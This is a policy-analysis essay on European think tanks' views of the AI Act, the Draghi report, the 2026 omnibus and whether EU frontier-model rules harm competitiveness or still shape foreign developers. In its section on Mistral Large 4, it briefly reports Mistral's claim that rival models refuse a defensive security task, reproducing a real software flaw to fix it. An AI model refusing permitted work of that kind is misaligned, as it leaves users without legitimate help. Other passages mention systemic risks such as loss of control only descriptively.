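# European think tanks on whether competitiveness and frontier AI regulation can coexist

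## The Draghi report, the AI Act and the institutes in the debate

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable AI models. Some weeks after it entered into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, published a report on how the EU could raise its productivity. He counted EU technology laws among the obstacles. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has since worked to make digital laws cheaper to follow while beginning to enforce the newest of them. Researchers at European think tanks disagree about whether the two policies can coexist. Much of the disagreement is about what Draghi asked for and which part of the AI Act a given reform would change.

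### Draghi's diagnosis

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen requested the report in September 2023, according to the Commission's web page *The future of European competitiveness*. A year later, Draghi (2024) began the report, also titled *The future of European competitiveness*, with the widening gap in output between the EU and the United States. At constant prices, EU gross domestic product was slightly more than 15% below that of the United States in 2002 and 30% below it in 2023. Adjusted for purchasing power, the 2023 gap shrinks to 12%, but per person it is still 34%, and lower productivity accounts for about 70% of the per-person gap.

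Draghi traced the productivity gap largely to digital technology. Europe produced few new technology companies during the first internet boom, and its other industries were slow to adopt digital technology. Excluding the main information and communication sectors, productivity grew by 0.6% a year in the EU between 2000 and 2019, against 0.8% in the US. He saw AI as a second chance that Europe risked missing too. American developers had built around 70% of foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many products) since 2017. US companies attracted 61% of global funding for AI start-ups and EU companies 6%. In 2023, 30% of large European businesses had adopted AI but only 7% of small and medium-sized ones.

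Draghi treated regulation as one cause among several. He also blamed an industrial structure in which car makers still dominate research spending, a single market that remains split along national lines, and public research money spread over too many fields. He counted around 100 technology-focused laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He objected that many of these laws prescribe business practices in advance to avert possible harms. His example was the AI Act's additional requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing, a threshold he noted some leading models had already passed. Large companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply, but young ones may decide not to operate in Europe.

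In September 2024 the Italian news agency ANSA (2024) quoted Draghi more bluntly on the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law: "we are self-destructing, we are killing our companies". His report proposed narrower changes than the remark suggests. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he wanted simpler rules, uniform application of the GDPR and an end to its overlaps with the AI Act. In *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness*, a European Parliament research service briefing, Marcelin (2025) cautioned that simplification alone might not be enough to boost innovation.

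Most of the Draghi report is about subjects other than AI regulation, such as energy prices, defence and capital markets. Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, tracked more than 560 of the report's recommendations and found in 2026 that the EU had implemented 30% of them.

### The speech of September 2025

On 16 September 2025, a year after his report, Draghi reviewed progress at a conference in Brussels. People on both sides of the argument cite this speech, often loosely. His most far-reaching demand concerned the GDPR, for which he relayed companies' wish for a "radical simplification" (Draghi 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). He called the AI Act "another source of uncertainty" and then went through it stage by stage.

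Draghi thought the first rules, including the ban on certain uses of AI, had taken effect without major complications. He said the codes of practice that most major developers had signed, and the guidelines the Commission issued that August, "have clarified responsibilities". He objected to the next stage, the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and health, and said "implementation of this stage should be paused until we better understand the drawbacks". Euronews (2025) also reported his call to pause the high-risk rules but no criticism of the codes of practice.

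So Draghi did not ask for a pause in the rules on general-purpose models. But he also said that enforcement in general should rest on assessment after the fact, "judging models by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks", and that principle could apply to those rules too. He did not say how it would apply to duties that developers must meet before anyone is harmed.

On the day of the speech, the Commission opened a call for views on a package to simplify digital law, as Slaughter and May's *Can Brussels change* recounts.

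### Two sets of duties in the AI Act

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the Act as regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A model is the trained core, such as the one behind a chatbot, while a system is a product built around a model, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. The two can come from different companies. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted systems by risk. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added the chapter on general-purpose models when they negotiated the text.

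The AI Act can classify a system as high-risk if it is a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one (Annex I). It can also do so if the system serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring, education or border control (Annex III). Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and show before sale that the system meets the requirements. Many of the firms affected are manufacturers, hospital suppliers or software companies that have never trained a large model.

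Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Much heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Its examples are a model helping someone make chemical or biological weapons and people losing control of a model that acts autonomously.

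The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, which is ten trillion trillion. The developer must notify the Commission and may try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the line. Under Article 55 the provider of a systemic-risk model must:

- evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
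- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The number of models above the Act's threshold has grown quickly. In March 2024, according to Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* (2024), no available model reached it. Six months later, Draghi wrote that some did. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross it within months. It also reported that experts and national governments were urging an update, to which the Commission had not committed. The Commission can amend the threshold without reopening the Act.

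The Code of Practice of July 2025 translates these duties into working procedures. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk. Companies can choose whether to sign, but the duties bind them either way. The Code has weaker legal standing than a harmonised standard, which is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies that follow such a standard are presumed to comply with the law, but the European Parliamentary Research Service points out that signing the Code does not give them this presumption. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

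### What the AI omnibus changed

Delays to standards were the immediate reason for reopening the Act. The Commission had requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws, and its AI part entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) sets out. That was six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply.

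The adopted text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postpones the duties for the listed sensitive uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It also adds a ban to the Act, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, where that is the system's purpose or where the provider has failed to take reasonable precautions.

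The omnibus changes no duty specific to systemic-risk models, because it leaves Articles 51 to 55 alone. These contain the computing threshold, the notification procedure and the obligations listed above. It does rewrite Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer give a code general validity through a binding act, but must still assess whether a code covers the obligations and publish the result. A change to Article 25 may also affect developers of general-purpose models. The article now lists AI models among the components whose suppliers must agree in writing what information and technical access they will give to the maker of a high-risk system. A breach can now bring a fine.

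Commentators variously describe the omnibus as simplification, delay or deregulation, and its articles contain something of each.

*Simplification* makes a rule cheaper to follow without lowering the protection it gives. Under the amended Article 11, for instance, smaller companies must still document a high-risk system, but they may use a short form that the Commission will draw up and assessors must accept.

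*Delay* postpones a rule without changing it, as with the high-risk duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the omnibus mostly bought time. Delay also has a lasting effect, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so a later start exempts more systems.

*Deregulation* here means lowering what a rule requires, though Mario Mariniello, an economist at Bruegel, uses the word for any cut in regulatory burden. The change in the omnibus that comes closest to deregulation is to the duty on AI literacy. Companies that provide or use AI systems previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now "support the development" of that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level. The legislators said the omnibus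 as a whole aimed to ease compliance without reducing protection.

Some changes are harder to classify. AI in machinery moves from the Act's main high-risk regime to the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add corresponding safety requirements to that law, to apply by 2 August 2028, and whether protection stays the same will depend on those requirements.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

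Developers of general-purpose models faced no fines from the Commission during the first year of their duties, which ended on 2 August 2026. The omnibus did not change this timetable, so enforcement against model developers began more than a year before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

The Commission can now demand documents from a provider and evaluate a model itself, to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. It can require the provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine a provider for breaking the rules, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure the Commission has requested. Under Article 101 of the Act, the fine can be up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

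The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators may ask for a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its source code and any level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also have the company switch off logging so that it cannot watch the tests. The Commission may appoint outside experts as evaluators if they are independent of the developer. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the law to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Before imposing a fine, the Commission gives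 the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings in writing.

National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, but the omnibus shifts part of that work to Brussels. It gives the AI Office sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines.

### The institutes

Four institutes supply much of the analysis. Bruegel, which began work in Brussels in 2005, specialises in economic policy. Its members, including EU governments, companies and public institutions, fund most of its work. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), also in Brussels, was founded in 1983 and covers a broad range of EU policy, including the detail of digital regulation. It earns much of its income from research contracts, many with EU institutions, and collects membership fees from companies and other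 organisations.

The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) has offices in several European capitals and treats technology as a matter of power between states. Foundations, governments and companies fund it, and George Soros's Open Society Foundations was an early and large donor. The Centre for European Reform (CER), with offices in London, Brussels and Berlin, writes on the EU's economy and foreign policy and relies mainly on corporate donations. The four institutes do not usually take institutional positions, and colleagues at the same institute sometimes disagree in print.

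## What AI rules cost Europe's economy

Draghi named regulation as one of several causes of Europe's lag in AI. Calling it a main cause would require showing that Europe's prosperity depends on building leading models itself, that digital laws explain much of its failure to do so, and that rules for frontier models would affect companies much as earlier digital laws did. Economists at Bruegel doubt both that Europe needs to lead and that its laws explain why it does not. The evidence that frontier rules would do similar damage comes almost entirely from privacy law.

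### Whether Europe needs frontier models

Bertin Martens, an economist at Bruegel, thinks Europe can do well without building frontier AI models. His paper *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024) starts with hardware. The EU planned to open EuroHPC, its network of nine public supercomputers, to AI companies. These machines were designed for scientific research and had no more than a few thousand of the graphics chips that AI training requires. The network's budget for 2021 to 2027 was €7 billion. Meta's most advanced computing centre reportedly held 600,000 Nvidia chips at more than $30,000 each, or $18 billion for the chips alone. Matching that at all nine sites would cost $162 billion, and Martens expected the chips to be obsolete within a year.

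Cottier and colleagues had estimated that the cost of training generative models was multiplying by 2.4 to 2.6 every year. Martens projected that if this continued, training a single leading model would cost $60 billion in 2030, and the infrastructure behind it could cost $500 billion. He thought even the largest American companies would struggle to pay.

A bigger budget alone would not be enough. Training a model is a huge fixed cost, and a developer needs many customers to recover it. Microsoft can build AI into its business software, Google into search and Meta into advertising. European start-ups have no domestic partner with sales channels on that scale, no very large European cloud provider and too little venture capital. Public funds might replace some of the capital but cannot supply the customers. In Bruegel's *Draghi disappoints on digital* (2024), Martens similarly complained that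 the Draghi report concentrated on telecoms, chips and cloud capacity and neglected business models. Draghi blamed electricity and property prices for the weakness of European cloud companies, but American companies pay the same prices for their data centres in Europe.

Martens therefore wanted Europe to prosper below the technological frontier. He expected most productivity growth to come from smaller, specialised models, which companies can adapt from existing ones at a fraction of the cost of training a new one. He accepted that this would leave Europe partly dependent on American developers. On his rough assumptions, a €1 trillion annual investment in leading models would break even only in a market with a GDP of about €72 trillion, equivalent to Europe, the US and other advanced economies combined. If Europe invested alone to gain independence, it would have to subsidise the effort.

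In this argument, regulation is an extra burden. Martens asked the AI Office for a "razor-sharp focus on pro-innovation implementation" of the AI Act, with low compliance costs and quicker guidance. His specific objections concern copyright and privacy, and he does not ask for weaker safety testing. He cites Longpre and colleagues, who found that copyright holders' refusals had reduced the available training data by 20% to 30%.

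The 2030 figure in Martens's October 2024 cost forecasts cannot be checked yet, but a European company has since trained a competitive model for far less than his numbers might suggest. In October 2026 the French developer Mistral launched Large 4, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, which took about two months according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Even at several times the chip price Martens used, those chips would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In a blind comparison of coding quality that Mistral commissioned, human judges rated Large 4 above three Chinese models and below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

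Capital has also become easier to find, at least for Mistral. IntuitionLabs reports that the company raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to install 13,800 chips near Paris. Martens underestimated what a European developer could do just behind the frontier, but his figures were for the most expensive models, which Mistral does not build. A successful training run also does not address his point about sales channels.

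### Mariniello's two public goods

In Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025), Mariniello calls EU regulation one potential contributor to the lag, "and probably not the most important". He puts more weight on the fragmented single market, including uneven enforcement of EU rules across countries. Zach Meyers, a specialist in digital regulation, likewise sees complex rules as a contributing cause but not the main one. Mariniello also cites a 2024 European Investment Bank survey in which 32% of companies called regulation an obstacle to investment and 44% called uncertainty a major one. Those answers are hard to separate because unclear rules also create uncertainty.

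His main contribution is a simple economic model of what a change in regulation does. In his model, the Commission tries to make citizens prosperous by using regulation, its only tool, to supply two public goods. The first is productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The second, which he calls digital fairness, covers privacy, safety, cybersecurity, consumer protection and ethical standards for AI, and can include independence from foreign suppliers. While rules are badly designed, a better rule can increase both goods, but once the rules are as good as they can be, increasing one good reduces the other.

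Many reforms have both an efficiency effect, meaning that the sum of the two goods rises, and a distributive effect, meaning that at least one of them falls.

Suppose, for illustration, that productivity and fairness both start at 50. If the Commission merges duplicate reporting duties, productivity rises to 55 and fairness stays at 50, for a total of 105. If it instead lets companies use more personal data, productivity rises to 60 but fairness falls to 42 because citizens lose some protection, for a total of 102. A Commission that cared only about productivity would choose the data reform, while one that cared about the simple total would merge the reporting duties. The ranking also depends on how much people value each good. If productivity counts double, the data reform wins by 162 to 160. If fairness counts double, the data reform scores 144, which is worse than the 150 from doing nothing.

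Mariniello objects that the Commission presents every reform as free of trade-offs, like the merged reports. He checked the impact assessments for 14 digital initiatives since 2019 and found none that mentioned a possible negative effect on growth. When the Commission loosens rules, it promises that protection will not suffer. He also assumes, with some support from surveys, that Europeans value digital fairness more than Americans do. If so, part of the productivity gap would reflect a choice, and better drafting could not remove it. He applies this argument to Draghi's remark that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU companies compared with American ones. The law makes data more expensive by design, he argues, because it limits companies to the data they need.

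Mariniello does find rules to cut. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, for instance, although developers already compete on accuracy.

Mariniello also distinguishes two kinds of distributive effect. A mitigating effect moves value between groups without changing how companies do business, as when EU law stops large platforms from favouring their own services. A steering effect changes what companies build. Martin and colleagues found, for example, that the GDPR had pushed start-ups in data-intensive sectors towards software that preserves privacy. Mariniello thinks steering works only before an economy has adapted to a technology. By that reasoning, safety duties for frontier models could steer developers towards safer designs if they are introduced early enough, though he does not make this argument.

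### Rare and irreversible harm

The model works well for reforms with gradual effects that a later law can undo. It is less suited to the harms that the systemic-risk duties are meant to prevent, such as a biological attack carried out with an AI model's help. Mariniello does not apply the model to these harms, so what follows is inferred from how it works.

Digital fairness includes safety, so an economist could try to subtract the expected loss from a rare disaster. Suppose a reform leads to 55/50, as before, but does so by dropping a safety test, which creates a 1-in-200 chance each year of a disaster that cuts both goods to 10. The disaster would lower the total by 85 points, so the expected loss is less than half a point. The reform gained 5, so it still looks worthwhile. But if the damage lasts 20 years, the expected loss from each year of exposure is 8.5 points, and the reform does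 more harm than good.

The model compares two states of the economy and leaves out how long the damage lasts. It also treats safety and productivity as a marginal trade-off, although a large enough disaster would destroy much of both. Mariniello wants the Commission to check its reforms afterwards against measurable indicators. This is sensible for privacy or competition, but for a rare disaster the indicators might look fine for years and then be no use once it happens. These objections do not show that any particular safety duty is worth its cost, since a test that fails to lower the chance of disaster only adds expense.

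### China and the timing of the lag

In Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026), Mariniello argues that Europe trailed the United States in high-tech research and development before the GDPR took effect in 2018 and the AI Act later. Europe's share of the world's spending in this area was 22% in 2003 and 18% in 2013, while the American share was 55% and then 53%. He attributes the gap to Europe's concentration on mid-tech industries such as car making.

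These two laws came too late to have started the lag, but they could have widened it. Europe also had privacy law before the GDPR, which replaced a 1995 directive.

Mariniello also cites China as evidence that heavy and unpredictable regulation is not decisive. China's best models were an estimated two months behind American ones when he wrote, even though Chinese developers must train chatbots only on government-approved information and face strict content rules, limits on sending data abroad, and frequent new decrees. He thinks energy and finance matter more. EU industrial electricity cost more than twice as much as Chinese electricity in 2024, and private investment in AI from 2013 to 2024 came to $471 billion in the US, $119 billion in China and around $50 billion in EU countries.

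China is good evidence that a heavily regulated country can produce strong AI. It is weaker evidence that regulation does little to hold developers back, since Chinese developers might have done better with fewer rules. Low investment is hard to separate from regulation as an explanation for Europe's lag in AI, because regulation may be one of the things that keeps investors away.

### The market-liberal case

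That last possibility is central to *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness*, a paper by Guinea and Sharma from the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank that favours open trade. They argue that compliance costs are the smaller part of the damage. In their view, data is now an economic resource, as land and labour were for earlier economies, so when a law limits access to it, companies earn less from digital investment and put their money elsewhere. Over time the whole economy specialises in other things. If they are right, Europe's low investment and its preference for mid-tech industries are partly results of regulation, and Mariniello is wrong to list them as separate causes.

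In *Europe's TechReg Paradox*, Sánchez de la Cruz (2025) blames Europe's lag largely on overregulation and a risk-averse culture. He wrote the paper for EPICENTER, a network of twelve free-market think tanks. He wants the EU to stop proposing new digital laws while it evaluates existing ones, and he fears that the AI Act will repeat the GDPR's mistakes.

The evidence on the GDPR is substantial. Guinea and Sharma cite Demirer and colleagues, who found that EU companies stored 26% less data than American companies two years after the law took effect, and reduced their computing by 15% relative to those companies. Janßen and colleagues found that a third of the apps on Google Play disappeared and that the number of new ones fell by half. Sánchez de la Cruz cites Jia and colleagues, who found that European venture capital deals fell by 26% relative to American ones. CER's *Making the EU's digital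 regulatory reset count*, by the trade policy adviser Hannes Berggren, cites a Swedish National Board of Trade report which estimates that the profit margins of data-intensive EU companies rose by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less than those of American counterparts after the GDPR.

Some of these numbers measure effects that lawmakers intended. A law that tells companies to keep less personal data has worked if they store less of it, and some of the lost profit may correspond to privacy that customers gained. The fall in new apps and venture deals is harder to justify this way. Mariniello also cites research on the other side, including work by Lefouili and colleagues showing that privacy rules can encourage innovation if enough customers care about privacy. But he and the market liberals agree that complying with the GDPR requires lawyers, staff and systems that a large company can afford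 more easily than a small one, and that some markets became more concentrated after it took effect.

### From privacy law to frontier models

Guinea and Sharma acknowledge that the AI Act is too recent for there to be evidence of its effects. Evidence from the GDPR is the best substitute available, but it is a poor guide to the effects of the rules for frontier models.

Almost any business that handles customers' details has to follow the GDPR, whereas the systemic-risk duties in Article 55 of the AI Act bind only the developers of the most capable models. The GDPR also restricts the use of data, which is an input to thousands of products. Article 55 restricts no comparable input, but its duties add a cost for each model and perhaps a delay. The evidence on privacy law is more relevant to the Act's copyright duties, which affect the supply of training data, than to Article 55.

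The burden on small companies is also likely to be lighter than the GDPR's, at least for now. Training a model above the threshold generally costs tens of millions of dollars, so a safety team should take a smaller share of the budget than GDPR compliance does at a start-up. This too is an inference, because none of the Bruegel, ECIPE or EPICENTER papers estimates what the systemic-risk duties cost. Sánchez de la Cruz comes closest to discussing them, but in July 2025 he described the duties on general-purpose models as proposed amendments, a year after they had become law. He also worries that more than 30 national agencies will enforce the Act inconsistently. This is a reasonable worry about high-risk systems, but the AI Office supervises general-purpose models centrally.

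The lesson about uncertainty still applies. Developers that cannot tell how the AI Office will interpret a duty may postpone releases in Europe, and some may keep a model just under the computing threshold to avoid the duties.

### Who pays for frontier rules

American developers bear most of the direct cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, had identified 33 models by mid-2025 that probably reached the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. American companies built 26 of them and Chinese companies four. Mistral built two, and the Saudi oil company Aramco built one.

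European users lose access to AI models if developers keep them out of the EU or the Commission orders them off the market. In 2024 Meta delayed its most advanced models in Europe at the request of the Irish data protection authority, and Apple postponed its AI features there over EU regulation. Neither delay was due to the duties on systemic-risk models, which did not yet apply. But similar delays under those duties would hurt the companies that Martens hopes will prosper below the frontier, because many of them build on other developers' models.

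Mistral is the clearest case of a European developer that may have to bear the cost itself. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train and Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25, but labels both estimates as imprecise, so the older model could have been under the 10^25 threshold. For Large 4, a rough estimate is possible from the hardware. If each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and training achieves 20% to 40% of that speed, 3,800 chips running for 60 days would perform between 1 and 2 × 10^25 operations. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports three more weeks of training before the release of the weights, which would add to the total. Large 4 is therefore probably at or above the threshold, although this estimate relies on assumed chip speeds and Mistral could try to rebut the presumption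 of systemic risk.

Losing a selling point might cost Mistral more than paperwork. It advertises Large 4 partly as a model that will do security work other models refuse, such as reproducing a real software flaw to fix it. Mistral reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on one such test because they decline the task. If the AI Office decided that this ability created a systemic risk in a model that anyone can download, reducing the risk could mean giving up that selling point. Some of the required testing would cost Mistral little extra, since it already had security specialists and state authorities try to break the model before it released the weights.

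Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that the French government asked in January 2025 for the threshold to be updated before the duties began. Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged, more developers will cross it over time, and the duties will reach smaller companies, including European ones. The GDPR's record of burdening small firms most will then become a better guide to what frontier rules cost.

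## Whether the EU can still set rules for foreign AI developers

The effect of frontier regulation on competitiveness depends partly on whether developers apply EU rules outside Europe. Most developers of systemic-risk models are American or Chinese. If they follow the rules only in Europe, the extra safety means higher prices or later releases for Europeans alone. If they follow the rules everywhere, customers worldwide share these effects and companies in Europe are at no disadvantage.

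### What the Brussels effect requires

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term Brussels effect for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. She sets five conditions for it:

- The EU market must be large enough that foreign companies will not give it up.
- EU regulators need the expertise and the penalties to enforce their rules.
- The EU rule must be stricter than others, so that a product which meets it is also legal elsewhere.
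- The rule must apply to something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers. Investors, by contrast, can move their money abroad.
- Making a separate version for Europe must be impractical or too expensive, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

Where these conditions hold, companies apply EU rules worldwide because it suits them. Apple, for example, gave up its own iPhone connector everywhere after the EU required a common charger, as Zach Meyers recounts in CER's *In tech, the death of the Brussels effect is greatly exaggerated* (2023). Governments can also copy EU laws, which Meyers thinks they do mainly because they consider those laws well made and aimed at problems that many countries share. Either can happen without the other. For frontier models, the companies' choices matter more, since few countries have a developer to regulate.

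### Applying the conditions to a frontier model

Some safety work is hard to confine to one market. Developers train a model to decline dangerous requests and test its capabilities before release. They also guard its weights, because a thief who copies them can use the model anywhere. If Article 55 of the AI Act leads a developer to do more of this work, people outside Europe benefit too. Meyers adds that AI models improve with more data and human feedback, which makes a separate European model unattractive.

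Other safeguards are easy to vary. In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the version for general use, runs with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, is available only to selected organisations for defending their software. A company that can run one model with two sets of safeguards could also keep a stricter set for Europe.

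A developer can also withhold a model from Europe. Meyers thinks this is less tempting for companies that provide online services than for those that sell goods. A manufacturer can ship its goods to another country instead, but an online service can add users at almost no cost, so a company that leaves Europe loses revenue and gains nothing elsewhere. In 2023 he wrote that technology companies that threatened to leave typically backtracked fairly quickly. In CER's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025), he wrote that "until recently" many had backtracked, and that more services were arriving late in Europe or not at all.

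His argument is weaker for frontier AI than for social networks, because generating every answer requires expensive chips. When Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, Anthropic let many subscribers use only half of their weekly usage allowance on it for the first week. A developer that cannot meet demand can postpone its European release and sell the computing capacity elsewhere at little loss.

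### A shrinking economy that imports more

Hannes Berggren, the trade policy adviser who cited the Swedish estimates of the GDPR's cost, thinks the EU overrates its influence on digital rules. In his 2025 CER paper he counts adequacy decisions, in which the Commission accepts that another jurisdiction protects personal data well enough for companies to send Europeans' data there. He reasons that if many countries had adopted rules like the GDPR, there should be many such decisions. He finds 16, or eight after excluding European microstates, members of the European Economic Area and overseas dependencies of current or former member states. Meanwhile, Asia-Pacific countries are developing a common approach to data protection without the EU.

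This count is a strict measure of EU influence because it includes only laws the Commission has approved, and a country can borrow much of the GDPR without seeking or getting approval. It also leaves out companies that apply parts of the GDPR worldwide, even where no law requires it. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from a Washington think tank, makes the opposite criticism of EU influence, that poorer countries have adopted GDPR-like laws and lost innovation as a result.

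Berggren's second argument is that access to the EU's market will be worth relatively less, because the EU's share of the world economy has fallen and will probably keep falling as poorer countries grow. He acknowledges that an earlier CER paper by Meyers (2023) found digital rules less affected by this decline. Meyers reasoned that the most important importers set the rules in cross-border trade, whatever the size of their economies. The EU was already the largest importer of services in 2012 and now accounts for about 30% of the world's services imports. Institut Delors (2025) likewise found that the EU imports more digitally deliverable services than the United States, China or India. Berggren replies that this lead will also shrink as other countries get richer and buy more digital products.

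Both can be right, since Meyers describes the present and Berggren a trend over decades. The present matters more for frontier models, because the Commission will have to establish its authority over developers within a few years. But neither measures what a developer would lose by leaving the EU market. Services imports include travel and transport, and Meyers's figures for Europe's share of revenue (22% at Meta and 24% at Apple) are for companies that earn their money from advertising and phones. Europe's share of revenue at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would be a better measure.

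Berggren also sees the Brussels effect as a cause of over-regulation. He cites scholars who think EU policymakers hurry to regulate each new digital field first so that their rules become the world standard, whether or not Europeans are asking for a law. If other countries don't follow, Europe is left with the drawbacks of rushed rules and none of the intended benefit. He wants the EU to compromise more with partners such as Japan, Singapore and South Korea. ECDPM, a think tank that works on international cooperation, similarly sees the Brussels effect evolving into equal partnership.

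This criticism fits the rules for frontier models less well than the rest of the AI Act. Meyers points out that the G7 countries broadly agreed in their Hiroshima process on AI that developers of powerful models should be open about how the models work and take steps to make them safe. In his view, the Act makes those aims more concrete. He is more worried about laws that make unrealistic demands on foreign countries, annoy consumers or were drafted in a hurry, any of which could lead companies to comply only in Europe. Microsoft did this when it sold a version of Windows without its media player only in the EU.

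### Rules without technology of one's own

A different objection is that simplification itself will reduce the EU's influence. Raluca Csernatoni argues in *The EU's AI Power Play* (Carnegie Europe, 2025) that if the EU loosens its rules, it may end up with neither technological independence nor a say in global standards. Looser rules would not bring independence, she argues, because regulation is not the main obstacle to it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70% of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider holds about 2%. She cites a Bertelsmann Stiftung estimate that full digital independence would cost €300 billion over a decade. In her view, the EU would also lose influence, because other governments take its rules as a model only while it is seen to believe in them.

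The first half of Csernatoni's argument is well supported and agrees with what Mariniello and Martens found about the causes of Europe's lag. The second half is harder to establish. Her main example is the AI liability directive, a proposal to make it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had harmed them. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, but it had never become law, so it had little influence to lose. Credibility also matters more to governments choosing a legal model than to companies, which comply if they want to sell in Europe and expect to be caught if they break the rules. The 2026 omnibus left the systemic-risk duties unchanged, so the loosening she fears has so far happened in other parts of the law.

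*Control-Alt-Deliver*, a 2024 ECFR policy brief by José Ignacio Torreblanca and Giorgos Verdi, bases its argument on power rather than credibility and calls the Brussels effect "more an artefact of the recent past than a description of today's realities". The US, the UK and Japan had chosen other approaches to AI, large technology companies were pausing products in Europe, and governments had begun to treat technology as a strategic asset. The EU relied on other countries for more than 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure.

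Torreblanca and Verdi describe three dilemmas for the EU. It wants more innovation while upholding its values, a protected technological base without closed markets, and global influence while other powers compete for it. They do not think the EU has to abandon either side of any dilemma. Their proposals include an EU ambassador for digital affairs and "Tech Clubs", groups of countries that would coordinate export controls and promise one another access to materials, components and products.

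The brief, written before Donald Trump's re-election, warns about dependence on the US in the chip industry but does not discuss frontier models. The Dutch equipment maker ASML had restricted sales to China under American pressure, and European chip designs rely on American intellectual property. The brief argues that Europe should be able to make such decisions itself and should insure against changes of policy in Washington.

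Since then the US has also put direct pressure on the rules by tying them to tariffs. Berggren thinks the EU should neither tighten nor relax enforcement in response to such threats, but he warns against refusing to change a badly designed rule just because the US dislikes it.

### The American order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government cut Europeans off from two frontier models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days after releasing them on 9 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives this account and says the government's letter did not detail the security concern.

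Accounts differ on how far the order went. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), published five days later, says the government ordered both models offline worldwide. According to Anthropic, the order covered only foreign nationals, but the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time and so switched the models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) and an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), agree with Anthropic on this. The episode is an unusual case of Bradford's fifth condition. A national rule had worldwide effect because the company could not separate the users it covered from the rest.

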